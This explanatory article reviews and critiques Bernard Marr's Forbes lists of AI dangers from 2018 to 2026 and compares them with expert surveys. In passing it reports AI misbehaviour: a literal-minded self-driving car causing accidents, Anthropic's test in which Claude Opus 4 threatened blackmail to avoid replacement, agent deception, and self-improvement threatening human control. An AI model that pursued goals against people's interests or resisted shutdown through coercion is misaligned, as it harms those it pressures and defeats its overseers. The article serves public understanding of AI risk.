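# Bernard Marr's Forbes lists of AI risks, 2018 to 2026

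## Marr's Forbes column and the 2018 list of AI dangers

Bernard Marr, a business author, consultant and Forbes columnist, has published numbered lists of the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) since 2018. The main lists date from November 2018, 2023 (two lists, one of them with fifteen risks) and 2025, and an essay of May 2026 addresses the same question. Each is a separate article, not a revision of the last. The first list, which appeared in Forbes, is also on Marr's own site as *Is Artificial Intelligence Dangerous?* (2021), with the subtitle "6 AI Risks Everyone Should Know About". The site dates it 2 July 2021, which looks like the upload date, since two of his other AI articles have the same date.

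Marr's site presents him as a futurist and "thought leader" in business and technology. He has written more than 20 books, including *Data Strategy*, *AI Strategy* and *Generative AI in Practice*, and he advises and coaches large organisations. His main work is helping companies adopt AI, so writing about its dangers is a sideline, and the risk articles appear on the site among pieces on how companies such as Moderna, Coca-Cola and Caterpillar use it. A few of the newer pieces are labelled as sponsored, for example by T-Mobile for Business and Atlassian, but the 2018 list is not.

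### How Forbes contributors work

Marr is a Forbes contributor, an outside writer who publishes under his own name on the magazine's website. Forbes started the contributor system in 2010. By 2023 the company had at least two thousand contributors and a newsroom of around two hundred, according to *Big Business* (2023), an account of the company in the Columbia Journalism Review.

In the early years, Forbes editors approved writers rather than individual articles. Mike Federle, a Forbes executive, explained in *The Forbes contributor model* that contributors posted directly to the site once editors had accepted them. Josh Steimle, who ran a marketing agency, told the Columbia Journalism Review that he wrote 164 articles for Forbes in three years and received feedback from his editor about six times (*Will efforts at reinvention improve contributor networks?*, 2018). Joshua Benton of Nieman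 Lab, which covers the news business, wrote that contributors' work ran unedited unless a piece went viral, at which point a web producer might look at it more carefully (quoted in Roush, *An analysis of what's wrong with Forbes*, 2022).

Forbes describes more supervision than that. In 2018 its chief content officer, Randall Lane, told CJR that the company was spending more on recruitment and would drop the bottom 10 percent of contributors every year. A Forbes job advertisement lists training contributors and guiding them on ethical journalism among an editor's duties. The two accounts are compatible, because Forbes can train contributors and drop weak ones without having an editor check doubtful figures before publication.

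Forbes's published standards, quoted in *Forbes editor out; report says he took $6M from founder of firm* (Kellman, 2026), also forbid staff and contributors to accept compensation or favours from the people and companies they cover. Contributors must discuss any conflict of interest with an editor and, if the editor approves it, disclose it in the story.

Forbes has tied contributors' pay to traffic for most of the system's life. Until early 2018, about 60 percent of the 1,500 regular contributors were unpaid. That February, nine months before Marr's list, Forbes guaranteed each of them at least $250 a month, with more for those who reached traffic targets. The Drum (2018) reported that at least five contributors were then earning over $200,000 a year. According to an internal email of April 2020, described in TheWrap's *Forbes Ends $500 Guarantee for Contributors Who Have Seven Posts Published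 a Month*, the rates were half a cent for a one-time reader and one cent for a returning reader (down from five cents, but no longer capped), with a minimum of $250 for at least five posts a month. CJR reported that Forbes had stopped paying by unique visitor by 2023. *Forbes cuts dozens of contributing writers* (Brooker, 2025) reported that in December 2025 Forbes ended the contracts of dozens of contributors and told the rest to write at least two articles a month that "make an impact".

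A consultant may value the byline more than the fee. Steimle believes his first Forbes post eventually led to $3 million in revenue for his agency. Lane thought readers could tell contributors from staff because Forbes labels the two clearly, but Steimle found that conference hosts introduced him as a Forbes writer no matter how often he corrected them. None of these accounts is about Marr, and his own terms are not public. They do describe the system in which his 2018 list appeared, which rewarded readership and left most of the checking to the writer.

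### The risks on the 2018 list

Marr begins by distinguishing applied AI, which performs one narrow task such as recognising faces or searching the internet, from "generalised" AI, which could handle any intellectual task a person can. Most writers call the second kind artificial general intelligence (AGI). Marr adds that it would probably beat people at each of those tasks, which merges AGI with the stronger idea of superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human. His opening paragraphs are mostly about superintelligence. He cites warnings from Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates, and asserts, without a source, that recent developments have made superintelligent machines possible much sooner than people once thought. Most of the list that follows concerns dangers that AI can already pose "in its current form".

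The title mentions six risks, but the copy on Marr's site has five headings: autonomous weapons, social manipulation, invasion of privacy and social grading, misalignment, and discrimination. The closest thing to a sixth comes before the first heading, where Marr imagines an AI system that runs the power grid and either "goes rogue" or is hacked by an enemy. He doesn't number this risk or return to it.

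An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision for each attack. Marr mentions the fear that such weapons might develop a mind of their own, but he gives more weight to the more immediate danger that they end up with a person or government that does not value human life. He also expects that they would be hard to dismantle once deployed, and that a race to build them might replace the nuclear arms race. His evidence for the race is Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. The words Marr quotes are about AI as a whole and do not mention weapons, so they are better evidence for a contest between states than for an arms race in autonomous weapons.

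Marr uses "social manipulation" to mean using personal data and algorithms to pick out individuals and send each one whatever propaganda will convince them, whether true or false. His category of privacy and social grading covers monitoring people through cameras, facial recognition and online tracking, and using the results to score them.

Under the heading "discrimination", Marr objects to the use of data against the person it describes, even though the data may be accurate. In his examples, an insurer refuses a customer whom cameras have often caught talking on the phone, and an employer withholds a job because of a low "social credit score". Most writing on AI uses the term for systems that treat some groups worse than others, often because they were trained on skewed data. Testing a system for unequal error rates would not help the insurance customer, who needs a limit on what insurers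 may collect or consider. Marr's heading also extends the one on privacy, since both concern the same surveillance. The list omits job losses, a common topic in popular writing about AI.

#### The car and the airport

Misalignment is a gap between the goal an AI system pursues and what people want from it. Marr gives the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Get me to the airport as quickly as possible." The car obeys but causes a series of accidents because nobody specified that it should follow the rules of the road.

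The car in this example does not malfunction. Suppose it compares different ways of driving and picks the one with the smallest T, the number of minutes to the airport. The passenger wants something closer to a small T + H, where H stands for everything else they would rather avoid: injuries, broken laws, a ruined suit. People don't mention H to a taxi driver because the driver already takes it into account. A car that minimises only T will save one more second no matter how much H that adds. A more capable car makes the outcome worse, because it finds more ways to save time by reducing safety.

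Marr gives no source for the example. It very probably comes from *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an introductory page by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. In the institute's version, an obedient car asked to reach the airport as fast as possible arrives "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit", having done "literally what you asked for". Marr's car also does "literally what you asked". Both texts give Google's search algorithms as an example of AI, use facial recognition and internet searches to illustrate narrow AI, and mention the power grid as a system whose failure would cause harm. The institute names two main ways AI could become dangerous. Someone could program it to do something devastating, as with autonomous weapons, or program it to do something beneficial and it could find a destructive method. These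 correspond to Marr's headings on weapons and on misalignment. The page is undated, so it is not certain which text came first, but the institute's version is fuller and is part of a longer argument that Marr's column lacks.

Marr's omission changes the meaning of the car example. The institute follows it with a superintelligent system in charge of a large geoengineering project, which damages the ecosystem as a side effect and treats human attempts to stop it as a threat. This is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Marr gives only the car example and says the danger arises "if we aren't clear with the goals we set", so a reader could fairly conclude that a more careful instruction would solve the problem. The institute calls aligning a system's goals with human ones "strikingly difficult", and it worries most about systems that people could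 not correct after the first mistake.

### Three claims against the later record

Marr's section on social manipulation relies on the example of Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. He writes that, "if the accusations are correct", the firm and its associates used data from 50 million Facebook users to try to sway the 2016 American presidential election and the Brexit referendum. Newspapers had reported that figure in March 2018, but Facebook raised it to as many as 87 million in April, before Marr's column appeared. His caution was justified, because Britain's Information Commissioner investigated the firm and concluded in October 2020 that it had not been involved in the referendum campaign beyond some initial enquiries. Marr says that the affair, if true, illustrates AI's power for social manipulation. But the accusations describe an attempt to manipulate voters, which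 is weak evidence of power unless someone also shows that it changed votes.

China's social credit system is the weakest of the three. Marr writes that it is "expected to give" each of 1.4 billion citizens a personal score, based on behavior such as jaywalking, smoking in the wrong place and hours spent on video games. Many Western newspapers said much the same in 2018, but China never introduced such a national score. The government built a patchwork of records and blacklists, much of it aimed at companies. The best-known list names people who have defied court judgments, usually over debts, and bars them from buying plane and high-speed rail tickets. Some cities did try out points schemes for residents, which probably contributed to the story. The error also affects a second heading, where Marr's example of an employer rejecting an applicant over a "social credit score" depends on a score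 that most Chinese citizens never had. The broader worry still stands, because facial recognition and mass surveillance in China do not depend on a single score for each person.

Marr also quotes Musk as saying that the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" lay within five years, or ten at most. He introduces the quotation only as "a comment", so a reader in November 2018 would naturally have counted forward to 2023 or 2028. Musk had written it four years earlier. Reese, in the magazine *Entrepreneur*, dates the comment to 2014, and Bednar reported it in November of that year for the science site redOrbit. Musk had posted it on Edge, a site for essays on science, beneath a piece about the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's views on AI. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* noted that the comment soon disappeared. According to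 SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI*, Musk meant it to stay private, and it became public through a misunderstanding.

Counted from 2014, the window ran from November 2019 to November 2024, and no disaster of the kind the sentence brings to mind happened in that time. Musk had ruled out narrow AI in the same comment, so a fatal crash by a driver-assistance system or a biased hiring tool would not count in his favour. But he never said what would count, and his claim that there was a *risk* in that period could be true even if no disaster followed. He did better on the pace of progress, since general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT arrived within his ten years. Reese, writing to calm readers, had put the AI of the movies a century or more away. Marr could have avoided the confusion over dates by printing the year of Musk's comment.

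### Two companion articles

Marr filled some of the gaps in the 2018 list himself. *What Are The Negative Impacts Of Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2021) carries the same upload date, but a reference list at Charles Darwin University, *Issues and Risks in Artificial Intelligence*, cites it as a 2019 article. Marr's article has six numbered items. The first is bias in the usual sense, where people build prejudice into an algorithm or train it on skewed data, and it produces skewed results. His examples are recruiting algorithms that discriminated and a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that turned racist. Marr treats jobs, the second item, mildly. He notes that many people expect AI to create at least as many jobs as it destroys, and he calls for retraining. Next he asks what will give people a sense of purpose if machines take over much of their work.

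The other three items are regulation, hacking and terrorism. Regulation is less a harm than a difficulty in dealing with harms, because laws differ between countries while the effects of AI cross borders. Marr contrasts a strict Europe with a more permissive United States and China. He expects automation to make phishing and the spread of viruses too fast for people to follow. He imagines terrorists using autonomous drones, swarms of robots and disease delivered by nanorobots. The last has no example behind it, but the article gives it the same weight as biased recruiting, which had already happened. Misalignment, privacy and political manipulation are no longer listed. Apart from the drones, the two articles hardly overlap, so readers of one would have come away with a different idea of AI's dangers than readers of the other.

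Marr discusses the threat to humanity as a whole in *Is Artificial Intelligence (AI) A Threat To Humans?* (2021), which he built around a video interview with Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide public. Marr says early on that the AI people already use is a more imminent threat than a superintelligence. His list then covers jobs, weak rules and institutions, terrorism, manipulation together with bias, surveillance, and deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos of real people. Much of this repeats the earlier articles, including the robotic swarms and nanorobots. But Marr drops his earlier caution about 2016 and now writes without qualification that AI can be used for social manipulation, "as it was in the 2016 U.S. Presidential election".

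Bostrom, by contrast, considers "the biggest threat" to be the long-term one, that people will solve the problem of capability before the problem of safety and create something superintelligent without aligning it with human values and intentions. The two views do not strictly contradict each other, since Marr is talking about which danger comes first and Bostrom about which is largest. But Bostrom also says that the near-term effects of AI are "just overwhelmingly positive", while Marr's list consists of near-term dangers. Marr prints both views without trying to reconcile them. Bostrom raises existential risk, meaning human extinction or permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future, in the interview, but it has no entry of its own on Marr's list.

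## The two lists of 2023

By the time Marr published his next two lists, AI was front-page news. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and introduced millions of people to generative AI, which can produce text, images, audio and video. On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter whose signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, released a one-sentence statement urging the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer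 scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Marr's *The 15 Biggest Risks Of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) appeared in Forbes three days later, on 2 June. Marr quotes the letter but does not mention the statement. He may have finished the article before the statement came out, but the copy on his own site, dated 18 June, does not mention it either.

### Fifteen risks in June

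The table groups the fifteen entries by kind and keeps Marr's numbers.

| Kind of risk | Marr's entry | Remedy he offers |
|---|---|---|
| How AI systems reach decisions | 1. Lack of transparency | None |
| | 2. Bias and discrimination | Unbiased algorithms and diverse training data |
| | 4. Ethical dilemmas | Developers who give priority to ethics |
| | 14. Unintended consequences | Testing, validation and monitoring |
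| Harmful uses | 3. Privacy concerns | Strict data protection rules and safe handling of data |
| | 5. Security risks | Best practices for developers and international rules |
| | 13. Misinformation and manipulation | Better detection of AI-generated falsehoods |
| Power, work and money | 6. Concentration of power | Decentralised, collaborative development |
| | 8. Job displacement | New skills for workers |
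| | 9. Economic inequality | Reskilling, social safety nets and inclusive development |
| | 11. AI arms race | None of his own; he quotes the pause letter |
| Human abilities and relationships | 7. Dependence on AI | A balance between AI and human judgement |
| | 12. Loss of human connection | A balance between technology and human contact |
| Law | 10. Legal and regulatory challenges | New laws, including on liability and intellectual property |
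| The survival of humanity | 15. Existential risks | Safety research, ethical guidelines and openness about AGI |

Job losses, which the 2018 list left out, now take up one entry and much of another. Marr now uses "discrimination" in its usual sense. Autonomous weapons have moved from the first heading to the second half of the security entry, where Marr worries that rogue states or armed groups could get hold of them. He no longer mentions the self-driving car that obeys its passenger too literally. He now attributes unexpected behaviour to the complexity of AI systems and a lack of human oversight. He mentions misalignment only under existential risks, where he writes that AGI "may not be aligned with human values or priorities".

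Several entries overlap. Marr attributes economic inequality partly to job losses, "as we talked about above", and partly to the concentration of AI in a few large companies and governments, which is also entry 6. He puts autonomous weapons under security, although the arms race has its own entry, and his remedy for these weapons, international cooperation, would also suit the arms race. Entries 14 and 15 both concern systems that do things nobody intended, and they differ mainly in how capable the system is and how bad the result is. Merging the overlapping entries would leave about eleven risks.

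The entries are also of different kinds. Inequality is a harm, an arms race makes other harms more likely because competitors cut corners, and outdated law makes harms harder to deal with. Anyone ranking the fifteen would first have to separate these kinds, since it makes little sense to ask whether an arms race is worse than the accidents it causes.

Marr doesn't rank the risks. He introduces them all as "the biggest risks" and puts existential risk last, without indicating whether he considers it the least or the most serious. He does call the worries about AGI "long-term". Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had argued that week that it was "not too early" to set up institutions to deal with them.

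### The letter and the "Stanford University study"

Marr supports two of the fifteen entries with quotations. The first comes from the pause letter, which he uses to illustrate the danger of countries racing one another. But the letter's signatories were worried about a race between AI laboratories. The remedies differ, because governments can regulate companies at home, while a race between states needs some kind of international agreement. Marr also mistakenly calls the laboratories "intelligence labs", which could be misread as spy agencies.

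Marr leaves out how long the pause was to last and which systems it covered. He also overstates the signatories' warning. In his account, they warn that "AI tools" present profound risks to society and humanity, but they wrote that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" *can* pose such risks. His article makes the letter seem much more optimistic than it is. His longest quotation is the letter's most cheerful passage, about an "AI summer" in which everyone enjoys the rewards of the technology. It stops before the lines where the signatories point out that society has paused other technologies (a footnote gives human cloning as an example) and warn against rushing "unprepared into a fall".

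The other quotation, on misinformation, comes from what Marr calls "a Stanford University study on the most pressing dangers of AI", for which he gives no title or date. He quotes accurately from AI100's *SQ10. What are the most pressing dangers of AI?* (2021). AI100, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, is a project based at Stanford that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. The page is one chapter of a longer report, which Brown University (2021) announced on 16 September 2021. In it, seventeen researchers and other experts answer fourteen set questions. Their chair, Michael Littman, was a professor at Brown. "Stanford study" is a loose description, because the passage gives the judgement of a panel from many institutions and does not report an experiment or a survey.

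The date matters more, because the panel wrote about deepfakes and online bots fourteen months before ChatGPT existed. Marr's readers in June 2023 would naturally have connected the quotation with the chatbots in the news. The next AI100 panel wrote in November 2026, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it," a line Constantin quotes in *Stanford AI100 report* (2026).

The later panel went further than Marr on misinformation. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports the panel's conclusion that AI-generated images, audio and video have ended the assumption that recordings are trustworthy evidence. The panel also considered cybersecurity a major area of risk, described military AI as a transformative force in active conflicts, and found the development of the most advanced systems concentrated among a few American and Chinese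 organisations. These conclusions support Marr's choice of subjects in entries 5, 6 and 13, though his entries are too general to count as forecasts.

### Does AI create more jobs than it destroys?

In his entry on job displacement, Marr adds in brackets that some evidence suggests AI and "other emerging technologies" will create more jobs than they destroy, but he gives no source. The best-known figures of this kind come from the World Economic Forum, which regularly surveys large employers about the jobs they expect to add and cut.

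In the latest edition of the World Economic Forum's report, *The Future of Jobs Report 2023* (2023), published a month before Marr's article, employers expected nearly every technology, including AI, to create more jobs than it eliminated, with robots as the exception. They also expected 69 million jobs to be created and 83 million eliminated by 2027, a net loss of 14 million, or 2 percent of the jobs in the data. That loss appears to contradict Marr, but the totals cover every cause, and employers blamed the losses chiefly on slow growth, shortages and rising costs.

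Marr's aside had some evidence behind it, but the evidence on AI was thin. Half of the companies expected AI to create jobs and a quarter expected it to eliminate jobs, but these shares don't show how many jobs each company would add or cut. If 50 out of 100 companies add 10 jobs each and 25 cut 30 each, 250 jobs disappear overall, even though twice as many companies are growing as shrinking.

The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) projects 170 million new jobs and 92 million lost by 2030, a net gain of 78 million. Very little of that gain comes from AI. Employers expected AI and information processing to create 11 million jobs and displace 9 million, and the net gain of 2 million is tiny in a dataset covering 1.18 billion workers. They expected a net loss of 5 million jobs from robots and autonomous systems, so AI and robots together account for a loss of 3 million.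 Including the spread of digital access, with its net gain of 10 million, turns that loss into a gain of 7 million. Whether Marr was right therefore depends on what he meant by "other emerging technologies". All of these numbers are employers' expectations.

Marr's other claim about jobs, that low-skilled workers have the most to lose, has proved less accurate. By 2023 employers already expected less automation of physical work than they had before, and more automation of reasoning and communicating. They still expected the largest losses in clerical work, but by 2025 graphic design was just outside the ten fastest-declining occupations, two years after the Forum had classed it as a moderately growing job. The Next Web's *Stanford's annual AI report finds a widening gap between AI insiders* (2026) adds some evidence from actual employment, which is already falling among younger workers in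 the fields most exposed to AI.

### Five ranked risks in September

Marr's *The 5 Biggest Risks of Generative AI* (2023), dated 15 September on his site, counts down five risks. Data privacy is fifth, because generative AI depends on enormous collections of data, some of it personal and some of it other people's intellectual property. Bias is fourth, economic impact is third, misinformation is second, and loss of human control is "the number one risk".

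In the third entry, Marr revises the June list without saying so. He now expects automation to hit industries that rely on creative work and decision-making, and he writes of job displacement "on an unprecedented scale". He mentions neither low-skilled workers nor the evidence that AI will create more jobs than it eliminates. His attention to creative work fits what employers told the World Economic Forum about graphic designers in 2025, but those employers still expected AI to create slightly more jobs than it displaced.

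Marr doesn't mention that chatbots commonly state falsehoods with confidence, without anyone intending to deceive. His entry on misinformation is about generative AI as "a weapon for deceit", but accidental falsehoods were the more likely problem for most companies. In June 2023, a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented.

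#### How would people lose control?

Loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system, overlaps with existential risk, but either can occur without the other. A bank that loses control of a trading program for an hour may lose only money, and a group that used AI to design a deadly virus could threaten humanity's survival while keeping full control of the system. The top entry in September therefore differs from the last entry in June in more than its position. Marr attributed the danger to a future AGI in June but to generative AI in September, with GPT-4 as his example. The later claim is bolder and needs more argument.

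Marr offers less, saying only that generative AI, "with its relentless evolution", might spiral "beyond the grasp of its creators" and set off a chain of unintended actions. What "evolution" means here is unclear. People at OpenAI trained GPT-4 and decided when to release it, so progress from one version to the next does not in itself take control away from anyone. If Marr means that a system might alter itself, he does not say how, or whether any system could.

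The two documents he had quoted in June gave more definite accounts. The pause letter's signatories blamed competition for pushing laboratories to deploy systems that not even their creators can "understand, predict, or reliably control". The AI100 panel pointed to how easily designers specify the wrong goals, and it thought losing meaningful control would matter more as AI became part of society's infrastructure.

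Marr's June list already contained every step of a possible mechanism, but he never connected them. Developers racing each other release a system before testing it properly (entry 11). Nobody can see how it reaches its decisions (entry 1), and organisations come to depend on it until switching it off would be too disruptive (entry 7). Then it does something nobody expected (entry 14), and the people in charge can neither diagnose the fault nor stop the system.

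Marr's remedy has the same gap. He wants "dedicated oversight", strict regulation and "the reins of control" in human hands, which amounts to saying that people should prevent a loss of control by keeping control. He doesn't say what an overseer should look for or what powers a regulator would need. The AI100 panel of 2026 concluded that AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging, so his choice for first place looks more reasonable today than it may have in 2023, though he gave no argument for it.

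### Can a business reader use these lists?

Marr writes mainly for people in business, who could object that they can't act on his lists. A manager deciding whether to pay for a precaution needs at least a rough idea of three things: the probability of the harm now (p), its probability with the precaution (q), and the loss if it happens (L). The precaution is worth up to (p − q) × L. For example, if a hiring tool has a 10 percent chance of causing a lawsuit that costs $1 million, an audit that halves that chance is worth up to $50,000. Neither list gives even a rough indication of any of these quantities, such as "common" or "rare".

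Causes also matter, because a remedy for the wrong one does nothing. In June, Marr's remedy for bias was unbiased algorithms and more diverse training data. The AI100 panel described a case in which more diverse data would probably not have helped. Optum, a health company, had an algorithm for choosing patients who would benefit from extra care. Its designers excluded race from the calculation but asked the system to consider each patient's future costs. Among patients with equal medical needs, care for Black patients cost on average $1,800 less per year, so the algorithm treated them as if they needed less help. The fault was in what the designers asked the system to predict, so a manager who followed Marr's advice and checked whether the data included enough Black patients could easily have missed it.

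Companies also cannot carry out many of his remedies, such as setting international norms for autonomous weapons or writing the law on liability. They can test and monitor their own systems, handle data safely and retrain their staff, all of which Marr recommends, so the June list is of some use to them. But he mixes these steps with jobs for governments and researchers and leaves the reader to sort them out. The pause letter is not much longer than a column, yet its signatories specified who should do what: laboratories should pause, governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories refuse, and new regulators should track large concentrations of computing power.

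In Marr's defence, his stated aim in June was to encourage awareness, which "helps us engage in conversations" about the legal, ethical and social implications of AI. He wasn't offering a risk assessment, and a broad list suits his purpose. Somebody who has heard only about job losses and killer robots will find a dozen other subjects in a few minutes, and a manager whose company is about to buy a hiring tool may realise they should ask the seller about bias. Nobody in 2023 had trustworthy probabilities for most of the fifteen risks, and made-up numbers would have been worse than none. The extinction statement contains no probability or mechanism either.

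A broad list can obscure the most severe risks, though, and the people behind that statement had noticed a similar problem. They wrote in its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people were already discussing "a broad spectrum" of AI risks but found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe ones. They kept the statement to a single sentence to overcome this difficulty. Marr gives existential risks slightly less space than economic inequality, and a newcomer can't tell from his list that some of the field's leading scientists had just compared existential risks to nuclear war.

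Marr could have dealt with much of this without any numbers, by adding a few words to each entry to show whether the harm was already happening, as with biased hiring tools, or was still a prediction, as with AGI. He could also have given the titles of the letter and the "Stanford University study" so that readers could find them. The defence that he was raising awareness works better for the June list than for the September one, where he had only five risks to explain and told readers which was the worst, but not why.

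## The 2025 list, the 2026 essay and what experts rank highest

Marr published his next main list in Forbes in August 2025, almost two years after his list of five generative AI risks. *7 Terrifying AI Risks That Could Change The World* covers jobs, environmental harm, surveillance, weaponization, intellectual property theft, misinformation and, last, "AI Will Hurt Us". He describes these as "some of the biggest fears" about AI, so the list partly reflects what people worry about, not only what is likely.

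Environmental harm is new. Marr writes that data centres use energy "at rates comparable to small nations" and huge amounts of water, and cause pollution and noise. AI may eventually save resources elsewhere, but he points out that most of those savings are theoretical, while the damage is happening today.

Intellectual property, which came up only in passing in 2023, now has its own entry. Marr uses the word "theft", although courts were still deciding whether AI companies had broken the law by using copyrighted work. Two months earlier, a federal judge in California had ruled that Anthropic could legally train its models on books it had bought, but could not build a library out of pirated copies. In September the company agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over the pirated books. Marr was right that creators had a serious grievance, although the outcome of that case depended on how the company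 had obtained the books.

His entry on jobs is more specific than those of 2023. He names software engineering, voice acting and graphic design as fields where AI is reportedly already replacing people. On weapons, he mentions machine guns that can aim by themselves but fire only after a human approves. He adds that, as far as we know, nobody has yet deployed lethal autonomous AI. That claim was already doubtful, because a United Nations panel had reported in 2021 that forces in Libya used drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not say whether the drones had killed anyone this way.

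Marr's 2025 list omits bias, lack of transparency, the concentration of power and the arms race, which all had entries in June 2023. He gives no reason for dropping them.

### Runaway AI becomes "perhaps fanciful"

In September 2023 Marr called loss of control "the number one risk" of generative AI. The nearest equivalent on his 2025 list, "runaway AI", comes last. He describes it as AI that begins "developing and evolving by itself" in ways that may not suit human interests. He writes that it may seem "a more distant and perhaps fanciful threat" than some of the others, but that people certainly can't ignore it.

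Marr is doubtful because he finds it hard to imagine how ChatGPT could lead to machines "intent or even capable of maliciously harming us". But misalignment does not require malice, as the self-driving car example in his 2018 column shows.

By then there was also some evidence that the gap between chatbots and harmful machines was smaller than Marr suggested. In May 2025 Anthropic had published a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails indicating that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In most runs, it threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic's researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary use.

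### The essay of May 2026

Marr's *When Does AI Become Too Dangerous To Ignore?* (2026), dated 21 May on his site, is an essay rather than a numbered list. Its main new subject is AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own by writing code and operating other software. Marr notes that users have reported deceptive behaviour, and that an evaluation found Anthropic's Mythos model could launch sophisticated cyberattacks against businesses.

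Marr relies heavily on Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had written that society was not setting up guardrails quickly enough. Amodei also predicted that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation autonomously. But Marr argues that "the most pressing risks are more grounded in the here and now" than a superintelligence spiralling out of control. He discusses cyberattacks on energy and communications networks, job losses, agents that make bad choices, and people who become emotionally dependent on AI or lose their own abilities by relying on it. The last risk he discusses, which he calls "particularly insidious", is that those who control AI will gain extraordinary power over those who don't.

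This ordering is hard to reconcile with Amodei's forecast. If AI may soon build its own successors, runaway AI, as Marr defined it in 2025, could arrive as early as many of the job losses he worries about. Marr presents Amodei as someone who knows about risks, then sets the forecast aside without arguing, as he could have, that the head of an AI company has reasons to exaggerate what AI will do.

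His present-day examples also overlap with the loss of control he treats as less pressing. An agent that blackmails someone to avoid a shutdown is a small case of it. He describes such blackmail as one of several "reported instances", without explaining that the best-known case is Anthropic's test with the fictional company.

Marr goes too far when he cites the 2023 pause letter and concludes that "the people building AI think they should stop, but can't". The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed only the later statement on extinction, which does not ask anyone to stop. Marr also does not answer the question in his title. He asks which red flags people should watch for, but he lists risks without giving a level of capability or harm at which AI would become too dangerous.

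Marr returned to self-improvement later in 2026 in *What Happens When AI Learns To Improve Itself?* The article opens by suggesting that AI's most dramatic leap could come when "humans are no longer doing all of the improving". A year earlier he had treated much the same process as perhaps fanciful. But the opening is about how far AI might advance, so it doesn't show that he ranks self-improvement above cyberattacks or job losses as a danger.

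Others had moved in the same direction. *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, described the prospect of models that teach themselves as "ever closer to reality". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control. That warning is harder to dismiss as advertising because Anthropic is describing a danger of its own product.

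### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, whose answers can be compared with Marr's choices. It was a Delphi survey, in which experts answered anonymously over three rounds, read one another's reasons and could revise their answers. The rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. The survey covered 24 risks taken from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that sorts more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks.

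Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The lowest two levels are "negligible" and "minor". "Substantial" harm means, for example, 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" harm goes up to a million deaths or $10 billion, and "catastrophic" harm starts at a million deaths or $100 billion. The scale also covers harms that are hard to count, such as a global collapse of democracy.

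A risk's mean severity is its average level, weighted by these points. If an expert gave the five levels 10, 15, 25, 30 and 20 points, the mean would be (1×10 + 2×15 + 3×25 + 4×30 + 5×20) / 100 = 3.35.

The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments take no additional measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible and cost-effective efforts. The table gives the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual.

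| Risk | Mean severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The severity scores are nearly equal, but the chances of catastrophe are further apart. False information scores almost as high as dangerous capabilities because the experts expected it to do a lot of harm short of catastrophe.

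With mitigations, five risks stay above 10 percent. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm are at 12 percent each, while power centralization and "inequality and unemployment" are at 11 percent. All 24 risks stay at 5 percent or more. The figure for competitive dynamics, a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems to get ahead, drops by about 10 points. The experts may have thought a race is easier to restrain than the other dangers, but Saeri and colleagues note that risks with high starting figures also had more room to fall.

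#### How much weight can the percentages bear?

The 21.5 percent figure is the estimated chance of a catastrophe, which includes events far less severe than extinction, such as a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody. Forecasters in tournaments that used much stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, gave estimates of between 0.01 and 0.35 percent for the chance of a catastrophe by 2030.

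The figures also can't be combined as if the risks were independent, because the categories overlap and one disaster could count under several of them. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would fit both the dangerous capabilities category and the weapons and cyberattacks category. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85 percent. The researchers did not ask for a combined probability.

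The experts may also have been too pessimistic. They were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. Different experts rated different risks, with only 34 rating environmental harm, for example, so one pessimistic group could push its own subject up the ranking.

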